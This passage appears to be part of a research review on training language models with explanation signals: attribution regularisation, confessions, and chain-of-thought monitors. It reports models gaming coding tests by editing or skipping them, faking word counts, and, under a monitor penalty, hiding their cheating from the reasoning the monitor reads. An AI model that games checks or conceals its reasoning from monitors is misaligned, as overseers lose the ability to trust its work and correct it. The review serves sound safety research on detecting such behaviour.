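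Cheah and colleagues also acknowledge a more serious weakness. They used the original model to label which insertions mattered and didn't update those labels as training changed the model. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model's answers shifting to match the old labels. The researchers propose recomputing the labels at every step, but that would still leave open how the model identifies what influenced it. The model writes the explanation after the answer, in a separate prompt, and it could do well by learning which hints usually sway models like itself.

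### Explanations built from attributions

Instead of rewarding good explanations, a developer can write them and have the model imitate them. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this for Tulu-2, a pair of open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each text, they computed attributions by covering one word at a time. The word with the highest score became the basis for explanations in three styles. For the text "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, these were:

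- attribution, which names the word: "hate";
- redaction, which repeats the sentence with the word blanked out;
- counterfactual, which changes the word so that the answer should flip: "I love waking up early".

They fine-tuned the models on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples from the models' original training data so that they wouldn't forget other skills. To test an explanation, they edited the text as the explanation implied and counted the explanation as faithful if the model's answer changed. When the task was to classify the sentiment of short social media posts, the 13-billion-parameter model's faithfulness scores rose in all three styles: from 14% to 26% for attribution, from 11% to 20% for redaction and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. Across the three tasks, two models and three styles, 15 of the 18 scores improved. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the tasks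 mostly either barely improved faithfulness or reduced it.

The improvement also carried over between styles. A model trained only to name important words became better at blanking them out and at rewriting sentences to flip its answer, though a few of these comparisons rest on fewer than 50 usable explanations. This is the study's most interesting result, because naming a word that supports an answer and writing a sentence that contradicts it look like different skills. The improvement carried over less easily to other tasks. Training on sentiment in the attribution style raised faithfulness by 7 points on a logic task and 4 points on news topics, while the other two styles gave no reliable benefit on unfamiliar tasks. When the models could name any number of words, attribution again improved most reliably.

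A model trained on attributions may inherit their errors. In Doi and colleagues' own test, only 30 to 34% of the attributions they constructed were faithful, and only 33 to 44% of the counterfactuals. They reply that no one has truly faithful explanations, and that theirs only needed to be better than those the models wrote unaided, which scored between 9 and 34%.

The low scores partly reflect a limit of the test. With only two possible answers, if covering the most influential word doesn't flip the answer, covering any other single word almost certainly won't either. About two-thirds of the posts may have no single decisive word. If so, the trained models' scores of 26 to 30% in the attribution style are close to the best possible. But the explanations and the test both rely on covering words. If covering a word disrupts the model's answer because the input looks strange, the attribution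 will name the wrong word and the test will count it as correct.

Doi and colleagues also consider whether the models had learned tricks suited to the test. They note that the model trained on sentiment named words like "hate" and "can't" for posts but "Iraq" and "Google" for news, and stopped using negations when it wrote counterfactuals. They conclude that it may have acquired a general ability. The evidence is weak, because a model that named the word most typical of each label would show the same pattern.

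Another explanation for the higher scores is that training made the models less confident in their answers, so the answers were easier to flip. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on news topics fell from 82% to 60% after training in the attribution style. Its accuracy on sentiment rose, so this explanation can't account for the gains there.

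### A separate reward for owning up

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that, unlike the previous three, needs neither the model's probabilities nor repeated runs on altered inputs. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to write a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit requirements that the answer should have met, judges whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

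A coding model that edits the test and gets full marks keeps those marks whatever it confesses. A truthful report then earns a second reward, while a false one risks losing it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement to an "anonymous tip line", except that the informant also keeps the proceeds of the offense. Willison (2026) quotes the passage.

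OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It didn't count the words properly, but put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had. In its confession, it reported that the sentences weren't the required lengths. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it broke no instruction, so the share of violations that it didn't confess must be higher.

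The best evidence that the reward resists gaming comes from an experiment in which OpenAI used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to exploit the judge, which scored its answers higher and higher while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse. But the confessions became more honest, until the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will get past a judge. This applies Nanda's argument for probes to written confessions, and both arguments hold only while honesty is the easier option. When a judge can't tell whether an answer was flawed, a confession that reports no problem is as hard to check as the answer, and a model that can predict what the judge will miss has little to gain from admitting the flaw.

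OpenAI reports that in almost all missed confessions, the model really was confused, either because its instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model answered without a chain of thought, which matters if future models write down less of their reasoning. But OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, trained with relatively little data and computation, and warns that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. They also explain less than a faithful chain of thought would. A developer can learn from a confession that the model edited the date test, but confessions aren't designed to show how the model came to do it.

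## Does a corrected attribution mean a corrected model?

Ross and colleagues started from the premise that correcting a faithful explanation should correct the behavior it describes. This premise can fail even in a model with a single weight. Developers need it to hold if they want to know whether a model has stopped using a shortcut, or if they plan to keep reading the attributions after training on them, but not if they only want better test scores.

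### A penalty that rewards the shortcut

Suppose a model's only input is a spurious feature x, which is either 1 or −1. The model gives the positive class the probability

σ(wx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

where the weight w sets how heavily it relies on x. A simple gradient attribution measures how fast this probability changes as x changes:

∂σ(wx)/∂x = w · σ(wx) · (1 − σ(wx))

For a training example with x = 1, a light and a heavy reliance on the feature look like this:

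| | w = 1 | w = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability at x = 1 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Probability after flipping x to −1 | 0.27 | 0.00005 |
| Gradient of the probability at x = 1 | 0.197 | 0.00045 |
| Gradient of the summed log-probabilities at x = 1 | −0.46 | −10.0 |

At w = 10, flipping the feature switches the prediction from near-certainty of one class to near-certainty of the other. Yet the attribution is over 400 times smaller than at w = 1, because the probability is so close to 1 that a slight change in x barely moves it. The attribution accurately measures the effect of slight changes, but the developer wants to know the effect of flipping the feature.

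If training penalizes this gradient, the penalty shrinks as w grows beyond about 1.5. The ordinary loss also pushes w up, since the spurious feature predicts the label in the training data. Above that value, both parts of the loss therefore favor heavier reliance on the shortcut, while its attribution shrinks.

The loss that Ross and colleagues used avoids this trap, because it penalizes the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over both classes:

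∂/∂x [ log σ(wx) + log(1 − σ(wx)) ] = w · (1 − 2σ(wx))

The squared gradient of the summed log-probabilities rises from 0.21 at w = 1 to about 100 at w = 10, so the penalty grows with the model's reliance on x. They chose this form because it worked best in practice, though they found the log-probability of the predicted class alone about as good. In this example the predicted class alone would be worse, because its gradient, w · (1 − σ(wx)), falls from 0.27 to 0.00045 over the same range. The summed version has a smaller flaw, which is that its gradient is zero for any w wherever the model gives both classes a probability of one half.

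### Checking with attributions that training didn't touch

A language model has many layers, so training has many more ways to lower such a penalty without changing what the model relies on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested for this by training with one attribution method and then computing attributions with others. If a model relies more on the words people marked as important, the other attributions should also move toward those words.

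They fine-tuned BigBird-RoBERTa, a text classifier, to judge the sentiment of short film reviews, with 15 runs per setup. The tests on unfamiliar data used longer film reviews and reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. They trained on three kinds of attribution: attention in the model's top layer; attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers; and gradient-times-input, which AMPLIFY also uses. They used two other methods, ALTI and DecompX, only for checking. Both trace how information from each word passes through the whole network.

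In the table, plausibility measures how well an attribution ranks the marked words above the rest, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. "Joint" training adds the explanation loss to the usual loss. The last four columns give F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

| Training | Plausibility of the trained attribution | Plausibility of DecompX | Long film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
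| Ordinary | – | 58.5 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Attention, joint | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Rollout, joint | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Attention, constrained | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, constrained | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |

Joint training on top-layer attention more than doubled the plausibility of that attention but did not change the plausibility of DecompX attributions. ALTI's score rose slightly, from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues computed the scores layer by layer and found that only the top layer's had changed. They conclude that the model "hacked" the explanation loss, because its lower layers kept using other words and top-layer attention doesn't show this.

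This model also did slightly better on all four unfamiliar datasets. It is unlikely that it generalized better because it had learned to rely on the right words, since the gains were almost as large with rollout, where the trained attribution hardly moved. A developer who saw only the trained attribution would naturally assume that this was the reason. Much of the average gain came from fewer runs turning out badly. On the long film reviews, the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4 with attention guidance.

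Why did the rollout attribution stay put? Training on the explanation loss alone raised its plausibility to 89.4, so the model was able to produce it. But the two losses pulled against each other, and Ferreira and colleagues had chosen their settings by classification performance. They therefore tried a stricter setup, which minimizes the classification loss subject to a limit on the explanation loss:

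minimize L_class(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b

with b close to the lowest value the explanation loss can reach. For top-layer attention, even this didn't move DecompX. For rollout, all the attributions moved, which suggests that the model really had come to rely more on the marked words. It then did worse on every unfamiliar dataset, and on familiar test reviews its score fell from 94.4 to 91.1. The same constraint on gradient-times-input cut the score on long film reviews to 75.8, with very large differences between runs.

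So an attribution that covers the whole network can correct a model if training enforces it, but here the corrected model was worse. The marks may have been too narrow, because Ferreira and colleagues derived them by a rule of thumb from sentiment labels on individual phrases, and such marks may omit context that a classifier needs. A looser limit might also have done better, and they leave open how much plausibility is best. They studied one model and one kind of task. Still, the result weakens the usual interpretation of gains like those in *ER-Test*, which also came from sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews. Kamp and colleagues, whose loss likewise acted only on last-layer attention, saw average improvements in 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on the model. For GPT-Neo, none of those improvements was consistent across runs.

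### Random regions worked as well

Research on visual question answering had run into the same problem earlier. In this task, a model answers a question about an image, but it can often guess the answer from the question alone. Such guesses often fail on the dataset VQA-CPv2, because the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points by making models more sensitive to the image regions that people considered relevant.

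Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. The unguided model scored 40.1%. HINT scored 48.2% with human cues, 48.0% with inverted cues that marked irrelevant regions as important, and 48.1% with random cues. Random cues worked even when they changed on every pass through the data. The results for SCR were similar, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The versions of HINT also overlapped by about 90% in which questions they got right and wrong.

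Their explanation is that any such penalty interferes with learning the training data, so the model picks up less of the habit of guessing from the question. HINT's accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, where the common answers don't change between training and test, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test the explanation, they dropped the cues and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer toward zero, including the correct one. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, accuracy was 48.9%, as good as HINT's.

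Training HINT on the human cues had some effect on its attributions. The region that most influenced its answer was among the three most relevant regions more often than in the other versions. But this was true for only 30% of its correct answers, and it was no more accurate than the other versions.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests are unfair to the methods. Many questions concern objects that the image detector missed or misidentified, so the input doesn't contain what the model is supposed to look at. Some training cues are also wrong. In one dataset, matching cues by position instead of by meaning raised the average number of "relevant" objects per question from 2.6 to 5.4. This noise could explain why human cues did no better than random ones, but not why random ones added eight points.

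### When the human information does matter

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, took up the challenge and made random cues a standard control. Their method combines four training objectives:

- sufficiency: answer correctly when only the important regions are visible;
- uncertainty: spread the probability evenly over the answers when only unimportant regions are visible;
- invariance: keep the attributions of unimportant regions near zero;
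- alignment: make the attributions resemble the human ones.

On CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, a model called UpDn was tested on data with shifted answers. After ordinary training, it scored 36.8%. Training on random subsets of the image, with no human input, raised this to 39.1%, and VISFIS raised it to 43.8%. VISFIS with random cues lowered it to 33.3%. On two datasets of natural images, VISFIS again scored highest of the four methods and its random-cue version lowest, so this time the gain did depend on what people had marked. For LXMERT, a stronger model, the gain over ordinary training was only about one point.

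But more human-like attributions don't explain the gain in accuracy. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the rank correlation between human and model attributions, times 100. It was 28.8 for the ordinary model and only 22.7 for the much more accurate VISFIS model. Training with the sufficiency objective alone raised accuracy to 40.9%, but plausibility fell to 16.3. Across models, the correlation between accuracy and average plausibility was only 0.14.

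Ying and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they split four million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was, using the removal tests from *ERASER*. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation fully matched the human one, and about 12.5% of the time when it matched least. Among the least faithful explanations, accuracy had essentially no relationship to how well the explanation matched the human one. An attribution on the right object is therefore evidence of a correct answer only if the attribution is faithful. They caution that the pattern may not be causal, since easy questions, for example, could produce both correct answers and tidy explanations.

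They also tested whether measures of good reasoning, such as ignoring unimportant regions, help predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar data. A model's accuracy on familiar data predicted this with a correlation of 0.863, and adding the reasoning measures lowered the correlation to 0.852. Anyone who trains a model to rely on the right reasons so that it will be safe on unfamiliar data should still test it on such data.

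VISFIS combines two kinds of training objective. Invariance and alignment act on the model's attributions, while sufficiency and uncertainty use the human marks to edit the input and compute no attributions. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested the four objectives separately on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the corner, a type of background matched to the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole image. The test images paired shortcuts and clothing at random.

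The two attribution objectives moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images with everything but the clothing blanked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with a smaller effect on the attributions. These figures are optimistic for every method, because each was reported at the strength that scored best on the random-shortcut test. Blanking worked best for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, and helped little with the tint, which also covers the clothing. The benefits of the four objectives didn't reliably add up when all were combined, contrary to Ying and colleagues' finding.

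As with Ferreira and colleagues' classifier, the improvement in attributions carried over mainly to methods closely related to the one used in the loss. Attributions from other gradient methods also improved, but those from methods that cover up parts of the image improved less.

One case shows how an attribution can improve more than the model does. When a colored square matched the clothing 95% of the time, the combined method made the model more accurate and less reliant on the square, and its attributions moved onto the clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues then tested whether the high-scoring pixels mattered more by replacing pixels with an average value, first from the highest attribution to the lowest and then in the reverse order. The attributions did worse on this test than those of a model trained without any guidance. They interpret this to mean that the attributions had moved toward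 the clothing further than the model had, so they no longer showed its remaining sensitivity to the square. The unguided model relied heavily on the square, so its attributions could score well by highlighting it. If so, a developer who saw the guided model's attributions on the clothing could underestimate how much it still used the square.

*Where Not to Learn* (2026), which itself proposes another attribution penalty, warns that an attribution matching human marks doesn't show that the model's output depends on the marked features.

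### Change the input instead of the attribution

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) had already explained why editing the input should work better. A gradient describes the model only very close to one training example. In their toy problem, a small network classifies points on a plane and is supposed to ignore their height. With a gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes ran straight up and down at every training point, as intended, but curved in between, so the model satisfied the penalty while still using height. Only strong smoothing of the whole model straightened the boundary, and smoothing can also weaken the model's response to features it needs.

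They prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of regression functions. Even if the slope along the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, shifting that feature can still change the prediction. The change grows with the shift and becomes small only if the function is very smooth overall.

Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right answer anyway:

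ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max over ε of ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y), with every |εⱼ| ≤ κ

The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so ε alters only the irrelevant part. Training searches for the alteration that does the most damage, within a limit κ, and then reduces that damage. For the Gaussian processes, they show that the effect of shifting the irrelevant feature is then at most

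2C · (a/b) · δ_max · f_max

where a/b is larger for less smooth functions, and δ_max and f_max are the largest possible shift and output. C is the greatest distance, along the irrelevant feature, between any input and the nearest one on which training has achieved a low loss. If training covers everything, C is zero and so is the effect, without any extra smoothing.

The single-weight model shows the difference. When x = 1 and x = −1 have the same label, its total loss is −log σ(w) − log σ(−w), which is 1.39 at w = 0, 1.63 at w = 1 and 10.0 at w = 10. Relying heavily on x now increases the loss, and the best weight is zero.

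The method weakens when there are many irrelevant features, because damaging alterations are harder to find. Heo and colleagues analyze a case with simple random alterations, in which D irrelevant features all equal the label and one relevant feature tracks the label with precision K. The relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). If K is 10, its weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant feature and 0.01 with 990.

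They therefore also tried adding the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. The table gives each model's accuracy on its worst class or group. The digits are a harder version of the doctored digits Ross and colleagues used, with a decoy that fills half the image. In the leaf photographs the irrelevant part is the background, and in the skin images it is a colored patch that appears beside many harmless lesions.

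| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Altered inputs | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

On the digits, the gradient penalty suppressed the decoy but also much of the digit, while training on altered inputs kept the digit but didn't fully suppress the decoy. Combining the two methods nearly solved the problem. So penalizing attributions can help, but the developer has better reason to trust the correction when training also changes the feature itself in the inputs.

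### Explanations in prompts

Showing a model an explanation in its prompt can improve its answers without changing its weights, even if the explanation doesn't describe how that model works. AMPLIFY, for example, improved one model's answers with key words that described a different model.

*Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help a model only because they add text to the prompt. On 40 difficult tasks, the researchers added explanations of the answers to the worked examples in a prompt, and compared them with matched control texts. The real explanations did better, which suggests that the benefit came from the link between an example and its explanation. Only large models benefited, and explanations tuned on a small validation set helped considerably more than untuned ones. But the researchers wrote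 these explanations about the questions, so the result shows that models can use information about a task, and doesn't show whether a model's account of itself is true.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, come closer to that question by asking whether an explanation helps someone predict the model. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. There were 1,204 pairs of questions. The gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, were:

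| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The same evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's explanation after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Word with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

For Llama, the top-ranked sentence added 16.9 points, compared with only 4.5 for a sentence picked at random, so the attributions contributed something. However, when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions instead, the top-ranked sentence added just 3.9 points, while the chain of thought still added 17.9.

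A large part of these gains probably isn't specific to the model being predicted. Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict a different model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 points for predicting the other two models. In one of their examples, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, never an Eastern one. This fact helps predict any model that has read the passage carefully.

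The predictor may also have badly needed such help, because the prompts that Hong and Roth print include both questions and the first answer but not the passage. A quoted sentence would then supply some of the missing text, which could explain why whole sentences helped so much more than single words, and why even random sentences helped a little. Hong and Roth acknowledge that predicting a model's answers is different from showing how the model reached them.

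In their last experiment, they trained a small student model to imitate each of the three models, with or without the explanations as additional training text. Only chains of thought consistently made the student better at predicting its teacher's answers to new questions. The attributed sentences had helped GPT-5-mini when it could read them directly, but training on them did not reliably help the student.

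## Does penalizing bad reasoning remove the behavior or hide it?

A chain of thought can state outright that the model is about to edit a test, whereas an attribution has to be interpreted. A developer who reads such a statement may want to penalize the model for it. The model may then edit fewer tests, or it may edit just as many and stop mentioning it in its reasoning. A small calculation shows how the same penalty can have either effect.

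### Three behaviors and one penalty

Suppose the coding model can respond to the failing date test by fixing the parser, by writing in its reasoning that it will edit the test and then doing so, or by editing the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. All three responses make the test pass and earn a reward of 1. Adding a CoT monitor then cancels the reward for any response whose reasoning mentions cheating.

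| Behavior | Share of attempts | Reward after the penalty | Change in logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 5% | 1 | +0.04 |
| Open cheating | 80% | 0 | −0.16 |
| Unmentioned cheating | 15% | 1 | +0.12 |

The mean reward is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.2. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each behavior has a logit, a raw score that determines its probability: raising the logit makes the behavior more likely. One gradient step changes the logit of behavior i in proportion to

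pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where pᵢ is the behavior's current share, rᵢ its reward and r̄ the mean reward. For honest work this is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and for unmentioned cheating it is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. The two earn the same reward. Unmentioned cheating gains three times as much only because it was three times as common to begin with.

The gap widens over many small steps. Honest work first rises to about 9% of attempts, then shrinks as unmentioned cheating replaces it. When open cheating has fallen to 1%, honest work is at 2.5% and unmentioned cheating is at 96.5%. If the starting shares are swapped, with 15% of attempts honest and 5% unmentioned cheating, the same penalty produces 96.5% honest work.

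Honest repairs also have to pass the test. If only half do, the change for honest work drops to about 0.016, while the change for unmentioned cheating is 0.124, nearly eight times as large.

A real model can't adjust each behavior independently, and developers usually penalize drift from the starting model. Optimally balancing reward against that penalty would multiply the probabilities of honest work and unmentioned cheating by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at one to three. That is better than 2.5 to 96.5, but most of the attempts that earn the reward would still involve cheating.

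### What a monitor gains from the reasoning

The case for using a CoT monitor comes from a training run of what was then OpenAI's most advanced model. During the run, two hacks spread to nearly every coding task. In one, the model exploited a bug to end the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised an exception that made the testing framework skip tests. Both hacks leave a recognizable string in the code, so Baker and colleagues could later count them by searching for those strings, without relying on a monitor.

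The experiment compared two GPT-4o monitors with the same instructions. One saw only the model's actions and outputs, and the other also saw its chain of thought. The table gives each monitor's recall, the share of actual hacks it flagged.

| What the monitor saw | Early exit | Skipped tests | Both hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

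The CoT monitor caught more hacks with only a slightly higher share of false alarms. About 77% of what it flagged was one of these two hacks, compared with 81% for the other monitor, and some of the rest was other kinds of cheating. GPT-4o did this despite being a weaker programmer than the model it monitored, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini caught only 12% of the hacks, partly because it often failed to give a verdict.

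The monitor also caught rarer hacks. In one case the model decompiled a reference solution that someone had left in the task by mistake, and in another it wrote a fake local version of pandas, a widely used data library, to get past the tests. Nobody knows what share of these one-off hacks the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues hadn't come across many, but they hadn't looked systematically. They also found CoT monitors less effective against simple hacks that need no deliberation, such as a trigger phrase that happens to fool a reward model.

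In two of the misses the paper prints, GPT-4o noticed the hack but excused it, once because the model had also written some correct code and once because GPT-4o thought the skipped tests covered only optional features. Better instructions might have fixed this, since the information was in the text.

### Putting the monitor in the reward

Baker and colleagues then tested separately what happens when the monitor's verdict is part of the reward. They gave a less capable model small codebases with failing tests. The model could edit the tests, although they had instructed it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. For this experiment they showed the monitor, GPT-4o, only the chain of thought, so that any change in its performance would reflect a change in the reasoning.

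Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and wrote about it plainly in its reasoning. In an example that OpenAI published, it proposed adding a function that would skip all the tests, and then added it. By the middle of training, the monitor caught almost every cheat. Its recall rose because the model's reasoning had become more explicit, not because anyone had updated the monitor.

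In the penalized version, an attempt earned a reward only if it passed all the tests and the monitor did not flag it. The model trained this way produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized model throughout training, and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

In OpenAI's example from the penalized model, a test checks that a counter is at zero. Most of the reasoning reads like ordinary debugging, as the model considers where the code might increase the counter and which functions to check. The model then deleted the check from the test and left a comment that the value might be 0 or 1. The last line of the reasoning mentions a "test adapted to behavior" as an alternative to fixing the code. A stricter monitor might have flagged that, so the "nearly zero" result depends partly on the monitor used.

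So the penalty removed some of the cheating and hid most of what remained, though the model may not have been making plans and concealing them. Editing a test takes very little planning, so training may simply have favored attempts in which the model made the edit without writing a plan first. Baker and colleagues describe the hacks as ones the model "did not explicitly reason about", which fits either account. The difference matters for harder cheats, because a model that merely stopped writing down plans it never needed might still have to write down a plan it does need.

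Both cases pose the same immediate problem. A developer who couldn't undo the changes to the tests would see more tests pass and the monitor rarely fire, just as they would if the training had succeeded.

The count of cheating is a lower bound, because a solution that hard-codes the expected answers passes the original tests and counts as honest. Some of the extra solutions counted as honest could be cheats of this kind. Baker and colleagues inspected attempts and concluded that editing the tests was the exploit the model learned most easily, so the undercount is probably small.

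The unpenalized run is an important control because models can cheat without mentioning it even when no penalty is applied. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, saw this on three tasks with a flawed reward alone. In Baker and colleagues' tasks, the unpenalized model still mentioned its cheating, so the penalty is probably why the penalized model stopped doing so.

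### Rejecting attempts instead

A developer can also leave the monitor out of training and use it to reject finished attempts. Baker and colleagues had each model try a problem up to 32 times, stopping when an attempt passed the monitor, and examined the attempts that passed.

In the three-behavior example, filtering removes open cheating and leaves the other two behaviors in their original proportions, so 25% of accepted attempts are honest. That share is low because the example assumes the monitor misses a lot of cheating. If unmentioned cheating made up 0.5% of attempts instead of 15%, about 91% of accepted attempts would be honest. The unpenalized model in the experiment was closer to the second case, since it mentioned nearly all its cheating in its reasoning.

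Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than the filtered unpenalized model and no more cheating. That advantage ended about a quarter of the way through, when accepted cheating rose quickly for the penalized model but stayed at the same low rate for the filtered unpenalized one. Filtering the penalized model's outputs as well made almost no difference, because nearly all of them already passed the filter.

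In the toy calculation, honest work also increases early on, but it eventually falls below where it started. In the experiment, the penalized model kept producing more honest solutions than the unpenalized one until the end.

Filtering also has a drawback, because it can reject every attempt. By the middle of training, the unpenalized model often couldn't produce a single acceptable attempt in 32. If a model openly cheated in 99% of its attempts, all 32 would be rejected 72% of the time. The developer would then have paid for a lot of computation without getting a solution, but would at least know that something was wrong.

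Baker and colleagues point out that a developer who could reliably measure cheating on every task could stop the penalized training before cheating rose sharply, and get a more capable model that was just as safe. They could measure it reliably only because they had built the tasks around one known exploit. Without such a measure, a developer doesn't know when to stop, which is the main reason OpenAI advises against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought.

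### How much rests on the setup

Baker and colleagues concede that hacks this simple could escape detection only because the monitor, GPT-4o, never saw the code. A monitor that also read the patch would have seen the deleted check. Developers would normally show a monitor everything, as OpenAI did in its large run, and then the model would need a cheat that looked innocent in both its code and its reasoning. Such cheats exist, since the monitor that saw only actions and outputs missed 40% of the instances of two crude hacks. But they are presumably rarer at the start of training, and that affects which behavior training reinforces.

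The cheats were also simple. A more complex cheat, such as building a fake version of a library, takes many steps, and a model may be unable to do it without writing some of them down. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues predicted that this protection would weaken as models improve, because larger models do more computation per token. OpenAI's Astra already fits that prediction.

The experiment used one family of coding tasks and a model that was not among the most capable even at the time. It shows that penalizing reasoning can produce obfuscation in the kind of tasks OpenAI uses in training, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens or how much cheating would survive a better monitor.

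### The same effect in open models

Outsiders couldn't check the result directly because it came from OpenAI's internal models and training systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduces it on open models in two settings. One uses basic Python problems, which the model can solve honestly. In the other, called Largest Island, only cheating earns the reward. In both, when the model was trained on the task reward together with the monitor's verdict, its reasoning came to look harmless but it kept cheating.

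The Largest Island result is less surprising than the Python one. The model had no honest way to earn a reward, so training could reinforce only cheats that the monitor missed. The Python result is more informative because the model could have earned the same reward by solving the problems, yet obfuscation still emerged. Having an honest way to earn the reward is evidently not enough by itself to prevent obfuscation.

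The study also tested linear probes, the simplest kind, on the activations that the model computed while writing its reasoning. The probes' recall stayed high after the monitor had stopped working, so the penalty had changed the text more than the information in the activations, at least in these models. This supports Nanda's point that one tool may still work after training has made another ineffective.

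It doesn't show that the probes would have kept working if their scores had been part of the reward, since training never used those scores. High recall also isn't enough for a developer, because a probe that flagged every attempt would have perfect recall. Cheating was also accompanied by a growing separation between the model's activations during the reasoning and those during the answer. One would expect this if the written reasoning had less and less to do with the code that followed, but the separation could have other causes.

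In other experiments on small open models, reasoning that omits the cheating has carried over to tasks that were not part of the training.

### When honest behavior wins

Training on an explanation signal worked better in the hallucination experiment, where Prasad and colleagues concluded that making honest repairs was easier to learn than evading the probes.

The setup differed from that of the coding experiment in several ways that could account for the result. Good repairs were common from the start. Before training, a single attempt retracted or fixed about 17% of the false claims that the probes caught, and the model made 32 attempts at each claim. If every claim were equally easy to repair, 99.7% of the sets of 32 attempts would contain at least one good repair to reinforce. The true figure is lower because some claims are much harder than others, but training rarely went long without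 an honest repair to reinforce.

Dishonesty also earned less reward in correcting hallucinations than in the coding task. A model that edited a test got the full reward for the coding task, and the penalty took it away only if the reasoning mentioned the edit. A false correction to a hallucination earned no separate task reward, and it could be rewarded only if the probe or the model judging its style and substance made a mistake.

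The two signals also covered different text. The probes were applied to the repair, the text that training was meant to improve. GPT-4o saw the reasoning but not the patch, so the model could write reasoning that satisfied the monitor and still cheat in the patch. Running the probes on a frozen copy of the model may also have helped. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the comparison can't show which mattered most.

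A high rate of honest success can't be enough. Yeung and Ramaswamy's puzzle model was already right more than half the time, but training it on the probe's score alone made it worse.

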